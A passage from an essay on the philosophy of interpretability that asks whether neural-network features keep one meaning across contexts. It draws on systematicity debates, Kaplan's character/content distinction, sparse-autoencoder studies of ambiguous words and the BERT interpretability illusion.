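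Smolensky's example doesn't yet show that one feature can mean different things, as contextualism claims. It shows only that several patterns of activity can represent the same thing, coffee. The units in the example even have fixed labels, since "hot liquid" means hot liquid in both a cup of coffee and a bowl of soup. But Smolensky chose properties with everyday names only to illustrate his point. He thought real units would represent something finer than ordinary concepts, so it is unclear whether any short label would fit them.

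The coffee example matters more for labels on whole patterns. If a researcher finds a direction by subtraction using only texts about cups, the direction will also represent the porcelain, so the label "coffee" will be too broad. A sparse autoencoder feature has the same decoder direction every time it is active. But if the model's coffee patterns vary, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each setting, as Bricken and colleagues found with the word "the".

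Smolensky's view of error would also undermine labels on single features. He proposed that a system's internal state represents its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals, which for a predictive network means predicting correctly. He also held that when the system fails, nobody can in general trace the failure to one component of the state. If so, a coffee feature that is active on coffins is neither right nor wrong by itself, and only the whole activation vector can misrepresent the text. Ablation makes this less convincing, because a researcher can remove one feature and see whether the prediction recovers.

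### Whether changing constituents can explain systematic thought

Smolensky was responding to a challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and explained it by saying that the two thoughts have the same constituents in a different arrangement. The explanation works only if "John" contributes the same thing to both thoughts. The essay *all the mental must be classical* summarises this as a requirement that constituents be largely independent of context.

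Smolensky's coffee patterns don't seem to meet this requirement. If a network represents the coffee in a cup by one pattern and the coffee in a can by another, the two thoughts have no exact part in common, and the ability to have one doesn't explain the ability to have the other. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) posed a dilemma for connectionism in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. If a network's processing isn't sensitive to constituents, connectionism can't explain systematicity, but if the processing is sensitive to them, the network is only a classical system built from different parts.

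Smolensky thought that connectionists could escape the dilemma, because a network can have constant constituents without storing them as separate symbols. He described a method for this, the tensor product representation, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. The network multiplies the vector for each item by a vector for the item's role and adds up the results. Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes

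$$T = \text{John} \otimes r_{\text{lover}} + \text{Mary} \otimes r_{\text{loved}}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role is (−0.8, 0.6). Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} -1.8 & 2.6 \\ 0.4 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this table by the lover role gives (1, 2), John's vector. "Mary loves John" produces a different table, but multiplying it by the loved role also gives (1, 2). John's vector is therefore the same in both sentences, and the role vectors account for the difference between the tables.

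Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this answer. Aydede reports in *Language of Thought* (1997) that they count one expression as a classical constituent of another only if the first actually occurs whenever the second does. John's vector, (1, 2), can be recovered from the table, but it is not one of the table's rows or columns. They argued that a process cannot respond to a constituent that isn't there.

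Smolensky published a sixty-seven-page reply, and McLaughlin (1997) answered part of it in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. By then Smolensky held that a network's vectors encode the tree structures of classical theory, and that these structures explain how concepts combine. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still thought that the solution failed. In work from 1990 and 1991, David Chalmers had tried to refute the objection by experiment. He trained a network to turn encoded active sentences into encoded passive ones without first unpacking them, and claimed that its processing was sensitive to constituents that never occur separately. Aydede concluded that nobody yet knew whether such processing could do everything the classical view requires. If it could, he added, the network would still have a language of thought, because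 the definition of a language of thought concerns how contents combine, not how the hardware stores them.

Many researchers who build and test language models still describe their work as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation. Success on new combinations of words is evidence of systematic behaviour, but the argument about constituents concerns representation.

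Systematicity gives invariantists some support. If a model can learn something about coffee from one kind of sentence and apply it in another, its states in the two cases probably have something in common. But what they share could be an overlap between patterns, or a vector that can be recovered only by someone who knows the role vectors, and a dictionary may contain no single feature for it. A model's systematic handling of coffee also does not explain why one of its features is active on both coffee and coffins.

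### Smith's argument from use

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against fixed labels in a personal essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He objects to an assumption he finds in much work on sparse autoencoders, that each direction a model uses stands for one concept that people can understand in isolation. Superposition doesn't require this, because a model could pack many directions into a small space even if some of them had no simple meaning. Smith then adapts a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's about words to question whether a label such as "Arabic text" can apply globally. His argument has two premises:

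1. A feature's meaning is its use in the network.
2. There is no guarantee that the network uses a feature in the same way on every input.
3. Therefore, there is no guarantee that a feature has the same meaning on every input.

The conclusion is modest. Smith doesn't infer that features do change their meaning, only that researchers shouldn't take for granted that they don't.

The first premise, a brief functional-role theory, doesn't specify which use determines a feature's meaning. Wittgenstein connected a word's meaning with its use in the language rather than in a single remark. If a feature's meaning likewise depended on its use across all inputs, the feature would have a single meaning. Smith's argument leads to contextualism only if we add that the relevant use is the feature's use on the present occasion, or in the circuit (a group of components that together perform one task) active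 on that occasion.

The best reason to let a feature's meaning vary by occasion is that a researcher explaining one output needs to know what the feature did to produce it, whatever it does elsewhere. The main reason against it is that a feature could then hardly ever misrepresent anything. If a feature means whatever the network uses it for at the moment, then a coffee feature that wrongly makes the model predict "espresso" in a passage about a funeral would count as having an unusual meaning on that occasion, not as being wrong.

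Smith's main evidence comes from some of the smaller models in Pythia, a family of language models. He studied how they handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost are". Several sparse autoencoder features seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. But across the whole dataset, many of them seemed to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most. Smith thinks these features still represent only the noun's number in the relative-clause circuit.

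He mentions this only briefly and gives no figures, and an invariantist can explain it without saying that the feature's meaning changes. Suppose one of these features is most active on plural words for officials in news reports and less active on "keys". The label "plural noun" is true in both places, and the narrower label "government officials" is a mistake that comes from looking only at the strongest examples. The case would count against invariantism only if the model also used the strong activations for something unrelated to number, such as predicting words about government, because neither label would then cover both uses.

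Smith's other example is the counter that a computer program often keeps when it repeats a step. The counter goes up by one each time and determines when the program stops. It doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so the inputs on which it reaches 3 may have nothing obvious in common. Smith sees no reason why a language model's residual stream couldn't contain similar variables, although he doesn't claim to have found one. He believes researchers have observed features for the nth item in a list, but he treats these as properties of the text because the model does that counting over many tokens, not within one pass through its layers.

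Anyone who writes labels from activating texts would have serious trouble with a counter, since they couldn't tell from the texts what it does. But a counter is consistent with invariantism, because the label "number of repetitions so far" is true of it every time the program runs, even though a reader has to understand the program to see why.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith thought that its general argument was correct and that he should have been more confident. He suggested that a better title would have said outright that the hypothesis is wrong. He also thought that versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single meaning had probably always failed because they lead to a regress. If a model understands coffee by activating a coffee feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands coffee. The essay includes a similar argument about chess from the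 philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a player finds a legal move by consulting a mental chessboard, we still have to explain how the player finds a legal move on that board.

The regress is a good reason not to treat "it has a coffee feature" as an explanation of how a model recognises coffee, but a weaker reason to doubt that the label is true in every context. A road sign means the same thing every day, even though it doesn't explain how drivers understand it. Smith wrote in his review that the view he had criticised had become much less common, and that people still find sparse autoencoders valuable for exploration, as approximations rather than as a way to find a model's true variables.

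### A fixed rule with varying content

Smith's counter always follows the same rule, but depending on the program's input, it may count pages in one run and customers in another. In *Demonstratives* (circulated from 1977, published in 1989), the philosopher David Kaplan similarly distinguished a word's character, which is a fixed rule, from its content, which is what the rule yields in a particular situation.

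The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking. When Ann says "I am hungry", she says that Ann is hungry, and when Ben says it, he says that Ben is. Their words have the same character but different contents. If Ben instead tells Ann "You are hungry", his sentence has the same content as hers but a different character. "Now" follows a similar rule for times. A speaker can know the rule without knowing the content, as when somebody who has lost track of time says "It is late now".

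A feature might also have a constant role but take its content from the prompt. For example, a feature might be active whenever a pronoun refers to the person named first. It would stand for Tom in "Tom thanked Sara because he" and for Sara in "Sara thanked Tom because she". The label "the person named first" describes the feature's character and is true in both prompts, while the label "Tom" describes its content and is true only in the first. Invariantism is therefore true of the feature's character, and contextualism is true of its content. Features that work like pointers, directing later layers to information elsewhere, plausibly fit this description.

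Polysemantic features don't fit the model as well. The word "bank" can also have different contents, but no rule determines from the speaker's situation whether it means the side of a river or a place that keeps money. English has two meanings for one spelling, and the context helps the listener work out which the speaker intends. A feature that is active on coffee and coffins looks more like "bank" than like "I". The two kinds of variation can be hard to tell apart from a list of activating texts, because in both a label fits some texts and not others. It can also be unclear which kind is involved when a direction that separates true statements from false ones reverses during a conversation.

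Kaplan's distinction between character and content can also make invariantism trivially true. After training, a feature's content can vary only with the input, so even the most erratic feature has a fixed function from inputs to contents. If any function can be a character, then every feature has a constant one. The rule that "I" refers to the speaker is interesting because it is short and people apply it. Similarly, a network applies the rule "the person named first" only if later layers combine the feature with information about who comes first in the text. If they don't, the rule is only a researcher's summary of when the feature is active.

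### Whether a longer label can be true everywhere

Invariantists can reply to all of these examples that when a feature seems to change its meaning, the first label was wrong and a better one would be true everywhere. This is often correct. The noun-number case needed a more general label, and a feature for the German article "die" needs one that mentions German. In both cases, we would say that the researcher misdescribed the feature after seeing too narrow a range of examples, not that its meaning had changed.

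But the reply can be extended to any feature. If a feature stands for $m_1$ in contexts of type $C_1$ and $m_2$ in contexts of type $C_2$, its new label is "$m_1$ in $C_1$ and $m_2$ in $C_2$". A feature that appears to mean coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries gets the label "coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries". No observation could refute a version of invariantism that always allows this, because each counterexample becomes another clause in the label. The disjunction problem led to the same result. A longer label therefore has to do more than fit the cases that prompted it.

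One test of a label is whether it makes predictions about cases that nobody used in writing it. Suppose a feature is active on "coffee" and "coffin", and compare two labels for it, "coffee or coffins" and "words that begin with coff". The first gives no reason to expect anything about other words, but the second predicts that the feature will also be active on "coffer". If it is, the second label describes what the two words have in common, and the feature never had two meanings. If it isn't, the second label is false and we are left with the first.

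The same test can apply to the condition in a conditional label. "Die in German text" is useful because evidence from German newspapers also bears on German novels. With "coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries", a thousand recipes provide no evidence about obituaries, and neither kind of text provides evidence about crime fiction. A researcher who meets a new kind of text therefore has to look at the activations again and add another clause.

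The length of a feature catalogue also matters, because a long one can fit the data perfectly and still explain nothing. Smith takes an extreme case from the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, in which an autoencoder is so wide that it has a separate feature for every data point. Each feature would have an exact label, but the catalogue would only repeat the data. Smith gives a smaller example with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features if the model combines them, but an autoencoder with too many features could learn all nine combinations instead. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could learn 100 combinations where 20 features would be enough. A list of the combinations would be accurate, but it would not show that the model combines colours with shapes.

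He compares this to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system. Ordinary numerals show what a good label for a context-dependent feature would look like. The digit 5 contributes five to 25, fifty to 52 and five hundred to 520. A list of these contributions would need a new entry for each additional place, but the label "five times the value of its place" covers numbers of any length. That label mentions the context, but it is a single rule that accounts for all the variation in what the digit contributes.

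Even a short rule may describe only how the researcher sees the data and not anything the model does. The label "coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries" describes how the model uses a feature only if later layers treat the feature differently in the two kinds of text. A researcher could test this by keeping the feature's activation fixed and changing the model's information about the kind of text from recipe to obituary. If the feature then stops raising the logit of "espresso" and starts raising that of "funeral", the model's use of the feature depends on the kind of text. If the effect stays the same, the label describes two kinds of text that activate the feature, but not a distinction the model makes when using it.

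Even if a conditional label passes all these tests, invariantists and contextualists can agree about every activation and effect of the feature and still disagree about its content. Suppose the feature is active equally often on coffee and coffins, and the model's information about the kind of text always determines which it is. An invariantist can say that the feature has one unspecific content, "coffee or coffins", and that the model represents coffee only by combining the feature with that information. A contextualist can say that in a recipe the feature itself represents coffee. The contextualist's description is more convenient for explaining a single output, while the invariantist's makes it easier to keep one label per feature in a dictionary. Both descriptions predict the same result in the test with "espresso" and "funeral", so that test can't show which is correct.

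## How a network turns ambiguous words into distinct features

The dispute over a feature that covers both coffee and coffins arises only if a network has such a feature. The best argument for fixed labels is that a network seldom needs such a feature, because earlier layers have usually processed the context before the feature activates. Attention adds information from earlier words to the vector at "bank", so a sparse autoencoder that reads a later layer receives different vectors in "she rowed to the bank" and "she took the cheque to the bank". It can activate a riverside feature in the first text and a finance feature in the second, without either feature changing its meaning.

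On this view, which features are active depends on the input $x$, but what each feature represents does not. Contextualism would then be true of words, while invariantism would be true of features. Similarly, a dictionary gives "bank" two numbered entries, each with one definition.

The argument has a limit, because language models of this kind read from left to right. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) gives the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The activation at "bank" is identical in the two sentences because the model has not yet reached the word that differs, so only activations at later tokens can reflect which sense is meant.

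### Early evidence from sparse autoencoders

The first large dictionaries seemed to support the argument. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature responded to a script, and their many features for "the" each responded to the word in a different context. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) then applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and reported features that were active on the same subject in several languages and in images. Some features seemed to respond to the written form and others to the subject, but one short label appeared to fit each feature.

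These findings came largely from features that the researchers had picked out and inspected, so they showed that a dictionary can contain such features but not how common they are. A label that fits in one script may still fail in another. Later researchers used words whose senses are known in advance, which let them count how often features separate those senses.

### How far apart the two senses are

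Scott and colleagues studied ambiguous words in three models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to a version of Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Each pair of sentences used one word in two senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations, which is zero when the vectors point the same way. In Qwen, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. But the model's next-token predictions kept diverging and differed most near the end of the network.

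To check whether the late activations still carried the difference, the researchers moved an activation from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. When they did this in Qwen's early layers, about 24% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. In the late layers, about 95% matched. A nearly complete transfer is not surprising there, since little computation remains after a late layer. But it shows that a model can produce different predictions from two activations that are close together, so closeness is poor evidence that the model has merged two senses.

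It is less clear how much of the distance comes from the difference in sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for the ambiguous ones. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while many of the ambiguous pairs come from quite different sentences. A fairer comparison would use the same word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

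Ait Hou and Hwa make that comparison in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. They took 407 words from a collection of texts in which people had marked the sense of each word, and measured how similar the neuron activations were in four kinds of sentence pair. Let $S$ be the average similarity. Their ratio for the influence of the word form is

$$R = \frac{S(\text{same word, different sense}) - S(\text{different word, same sense})}{S(\text{same word, same sense}) - S(\text{different word, different sense})}$$

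If $R$ is above zero, sharing a spelling makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, as the best case for fixed labels would predict. But $R$ stayed above zero at every layer of all nine models tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, so the shift from spelling towards meaning was incomplete.

### "Bug" in an insect text and a software text

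He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, show most clearly how fixed features could account for a word with several senses. They study the unembedding, which has one row for each token, so "bug" has the same row whether the text is about insects or software. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these rows, which splits the row $w_v$ of token $v$ into features:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

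Here $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{v,i}$ is the weight of that feature in the token's row, and $r_v$ is whatever the features miss. A token's logit is the product of its row with the model's final activation $h$, so feature $i$ contributes

$$c_i = z_{v,i}\,(h \cdot d_i)$$

The weight $z_{v,i}$ and the feature's direction $d_i$ are the same in every text. Only the activation $h$ changes, and with it the match $h \cdot d_i$. Suppose the row for "bug" has a weight of 2 on an insect feature and 3 on a defect feature. If the activation in an insect text matches the two directions by 4 and 0, the features contribute 8 and 0. If the activation in a software text matches them by 0 and 4, they contribute 0 and 12. The same word therefore has contributions from different features in the two texts.

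Qwen3.5-2B does something close to this. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" was 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The features contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06, and the leading features were related to defects, crashes and debugging. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the logit of "bug" was 7.7 higher than that of "error". The features contributed 6.2 of this, and those supporting "bug" included features for insects such as mosquitoes and bees. Several of the features also responded to more than one language. The mosquito feature had large weights on Chinese and Vietnamese words for the insect, and the defect feature had large weights on Chinese and Russian words for defects.

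To see whether this held beyond chosen examples, He and colleagues used CoarseWSD-20, a benchmark of texts labeled with the intended sense of one of 20 ambiguous words. They built a fill-in-the-blank prompt from each text and computed each feature's contribution to the ambiguous word's logit. For each sense, they selected the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it in the training texts. They assigned each new text to the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which counts every sense equally, however common it is.

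| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tested | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, selected with shuffled sense labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Whole final activation | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The control with shuffled labels did no better than always guessing the most common sense, so the eight features were not succeeding by chance. The last row matters most for the argument about context, because it shows that a simple classifier could identify the sense almost perfectly from the activation before anyone divided it into features. The activation already contained the context, and the features mainly show in readable terms what that context consists of.

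The study is weaker evidence about the features most researchers label. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations, while the study's features come from the unembedding. The method keeps each feature's weight in "bug" constant, so it could not have found a feature whose link to the word changed with the text. The study also tested "bug" as a possible next word rather than one the model had just read, and it was often an unlikely prediction. In half the texts, at least 173 other tokens had higher logits than "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B, and over a thousand did in the Llama model.

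The labels were less tidy than the accuracies suggest. One author checked 99 labels in the paper's examples and found that 85 were readable and 66 both fitted the claimed sense and contributed in the right direction. In the "bug" examples, one feature combined beetles with forms such as "buggy" and "_bug", mixing the two senses the examples are meant to separate. For "pipe", the features mixed plumbing with the Unix command of that name.

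### Features that ignore the sense

Researchers usually evaluate a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error and sparsity, but neither measures whether its features separate the senses of a word. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed testing sparse autoencoders on words with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa ran a test like this on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They called a feature sense-blind if its average activation in two senses of a word differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on the ambiguous words were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. A GPT-2 autoencoder with 128,000 features gave nearly the same result as one with 32,000, so the problem was not a shortage of features.

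Many sense-blind features can still have fixed labels, although Ait Hou and Hwa treat sense-blindness as a failure of the method. A feature for the spelling "bank" should be equally active in text about rivers and in text about finance, so the label "the word bank" is true of it everywhere. The same goes for a feature that marks nouns. The 18–36% figure is the share of features that don't help to choose a sense, so it doesn't show how many features have two meanings.

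In Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking case, one feature in a GPT-2 dictionary had similar activations in both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Its published label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is plainly wrong, since the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but this is hard to defend because the words have no form in common. A feature that is active on almost half of all inputs may represent something much more general, or nothing that a short label could express.

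Their experiments on GPT-2's neurons better support the view that labels can stay fixed across contexts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons responded very differently to the two senses of a word. A probe that read only these neurons identified the sense 91% of the time, compared with 42% for a probe that read neurons that didn't distinguish the senses. The researchers then replaced the activations of neurons selective for one sense with their average values. In one group of senses, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with the targeted sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Some of the neurons that distinguish two senses therefore also affect the model's predictions, mainly on sentences with the sense they respond to.

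### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

Grammar gives a finer test of whether features can be combined without changing. If a model represented "walk" in "they walk home" as the word "walk" plus a general verb component, both parts could have fixed labels. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how nearly this is so. They averaged a model's activations for each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$ and divided the average into four parts:

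$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The overall mean is $\mu$. The word component $\alpha$ is what stays the same for a word in both classes, and the class component $\beta$ is what all verbs or all nouns share. The interaction $\gamma$ is the remainder, which is specific to one word in one class.

The calculation is easier to follow with a single number in place of a vector. Suppose "walk" averages 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "talk" averages 3 as a noun and 5 as a verb. The overall mean is 5.5. "Walk" and verbs each average 7, which is 1.5 above that mean, so adding both differences to it predicts 8.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual average is 9, which leaves an interaction of 0.5.

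In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction was almost absent at the input and grew across the layers. For nouns and verbs, it grew to 10–24% of the structure in these averages, compared with 4–8% for the class alone. For subjects and objects, it was smaller, at 5–9%. Houghton and colleagues then removed the word component and the shared class direction and trained a probe on the rest. In the largest Pythia model, the probe still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

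So "verb" does not fully describe what changes when a model reads "walk" as a verb. A dictionary could keep its labels fixed by adding a separate feature for "walk as a verb" and another for each such word, which would make it much longer. Or it could have one verb feature and leave the rest of the change unexplained. The experiment shows that a few general features with fixed labels would miss part of what the model represents, but it does not directly favour contextualism, because it examined averages of whole activations and no individual features. Some of what the general features miss may come from the network's design. When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and classes simply added up, many of the networks with ReLU neurons still learned a slight interaction.

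### Whether polysemantic neurons detect one pattern

The best-known polysemantic neuron, which Bricken and colleagues also mention, is in an image classifier and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread such evidence. Cammarata started the 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

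The essay reports very different results for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay attributes most of the apparent mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds cases during training that are close to those it already covers. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

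If this is right, there is much less reason to think that networks use one unit for unrelated concepts. It would also help invariantists because neurons belong to the model and don't depend on how somebody trained a dictionary. But saying that a neuron has one main job is a weaker claim than saying that it has one meaning whenever it is active. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The history of the "diy" neuron explains why its cases belong together but doesn't supply a label for them. Somebody who knew only about "iy" and "diy" could predict that the next addition would be related, but not that it would be "do it yourself".

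Other neurons look less orderly. *DUNE* (2026) describes three in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron's automatic description scored 0.93, which is further evidence that a description can score highly even when the neuron responds to a mixture of things. Three neurons from such a small model cannot refute an estimate for a model over a hundred times larger. But Cammarata expects neurons in small networks to cover coarser concepts, not unrelated ones, and it is hard to see which coarse concept would include both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

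A neuron can also look coherent from its output even when its inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" to the model's prediction both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, does not mention John. The description "the name John comes next" fits both cases, although the program and the evangelist have nothing else in common. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That figure does not count neurons that contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, which are the kind a contextualist has in mind.

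*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable, though one of its examples is a Colorado neuron that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. Its sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining one prediction would therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

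Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend Cammarata's idea in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat the set of inputs that activates a unit as a concept in its own right, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. This is a useful reminder that a network may group things in ways English has no word for. But it fails as a defence of fixed labels, because every unit has such a set and so every unit would qualify for a fixed label. Disjunctive labels have the same problem.

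### Why separating senses is not enough

Features can score perfectly on a test of word senses and still have several meanings. Suppose one feature is active on insects and tennis, and another is active on software and cookery. Whenever "bug" means an insect or a software fault, the two features correctly identify which. Neither has a short label that is true in every context, but the test would not show this because it contains no text about tennis or cookery.

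Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data. For a concept surrounded by others, the best single feature reached an F1 score of 0.41, where 1 means the feature was active on every example of the concept and on nothing else. Seven features together reached 0.89, because each was active on many wrong examples but few wrong examples activated all seven. The same effect could explain some of the accuracy of the eight features per sense in the study by He and colleagues.

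Zhang and colleagues found that single features in a real model rarely matched human concepts exactly. In each of 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. One feature chosen for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to something like a "b" near the start. A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out test tokens but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Finding a feature that tells two kinds of text apart is therefore much easier than finding out what it stands for, which requires looking at everything else that activates it.

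## Labels that hold only for the texts they were written from

Researchers usually label a unit by looking at its strongest activations in one collection of texts, not at everything that activates it, so the label can depend on which collection they chose. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that such labels can be very misleading.

### Neuron 221

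BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each token, rather than continuing the text. Researchers often use the vector for a special token at the start to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector from BERT's final layer, where it has 768 entries, and treated each entry as a neuron. For each neuron, they looked up the ten sentences with the highest activations.

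Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked what songs mean, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described someone taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A fourth collection, of 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences, brought the total to 624,712.

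To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, such as a shared topic, a shared phrase or similar length. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or a random selection.

| Sentences | Number examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
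| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most neurons therefore looked meaningful to anyone who used only one collection. But across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, even after the researchers merged patterns with the same meaning.

### Why random directions looked meaningful too

A random direction is a list of 768 random numbers. BERT's training played no part in choosing it, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet the top sentences for random directions had a visible pattern as often as those for neurons did. A pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents anything.

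To explain the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could arrange a concept in activation space. If mathematics is a global concept, sentences about it become more common along a particular direction from any starting point. If it is a dataset-level concept, this holds only within the region that one collection of texts occupies. If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads to more of them.

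Local concepts are enough to produce the illusion. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. In another collection, a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the same direction. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so the four collections do occupy different regions of the space. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top tens, and one question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The song questions at neuron 221 are therefore much less informative than they seemed, although the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant sentences.

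The researchers also found some evidence of global concepts. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, 23–30% of the pairs of neuron and token passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four. Five different frequencies would rise or fall steadily by chance with a probability of 2/5!, or 1/60. If the collections were independent, a pair would pass in all four by chance with a probability of (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. Some neurons therefore have a stable relation to the text in every collection. But the tokens that passed most often were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "are", and someone who had read only ten questions about songs would not have guessed them.

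### Wrong labels and changing contents

A label written from one collection of texts can fail in another even if the feature represents the same thing in both. The label may be too broad, covering texts on which the feature is inactive, or too narrow, leaving out texts on which it is active. In either case, a better label might be true everywhere. A feature's content changes only if the feature is active in both contexts and represents something different in each. Neuron 221 appears to mean one thing in questions and another in novels, as a contextualist would expect, but a list of the texts that activate it can't establish that on its own.

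The evidence from neuron 221 supports the simpler explanation. BERT's final vector has no threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive, so every collection has a top ten, even if it contains nothing the neuron represents. Between pairs of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the strongest sentence in one collection activated the neuron less than the tenth strongest in the other. An invariantist can reply that a label doesn't have to cover such weak activations.

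The random directions are a more serious problem for the contextualist, because their patterns also changed from one collection of texts to the next, even though they have no training history that could have given them any meaning. A similar change in a neuron's patterns is therefore not evidence that the neuron has several meanings. The experiment shows that labels based on a single collection are unreliable, but it doesn't show what neuron 221 represents, if anything.

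### The same sentence in two scripts

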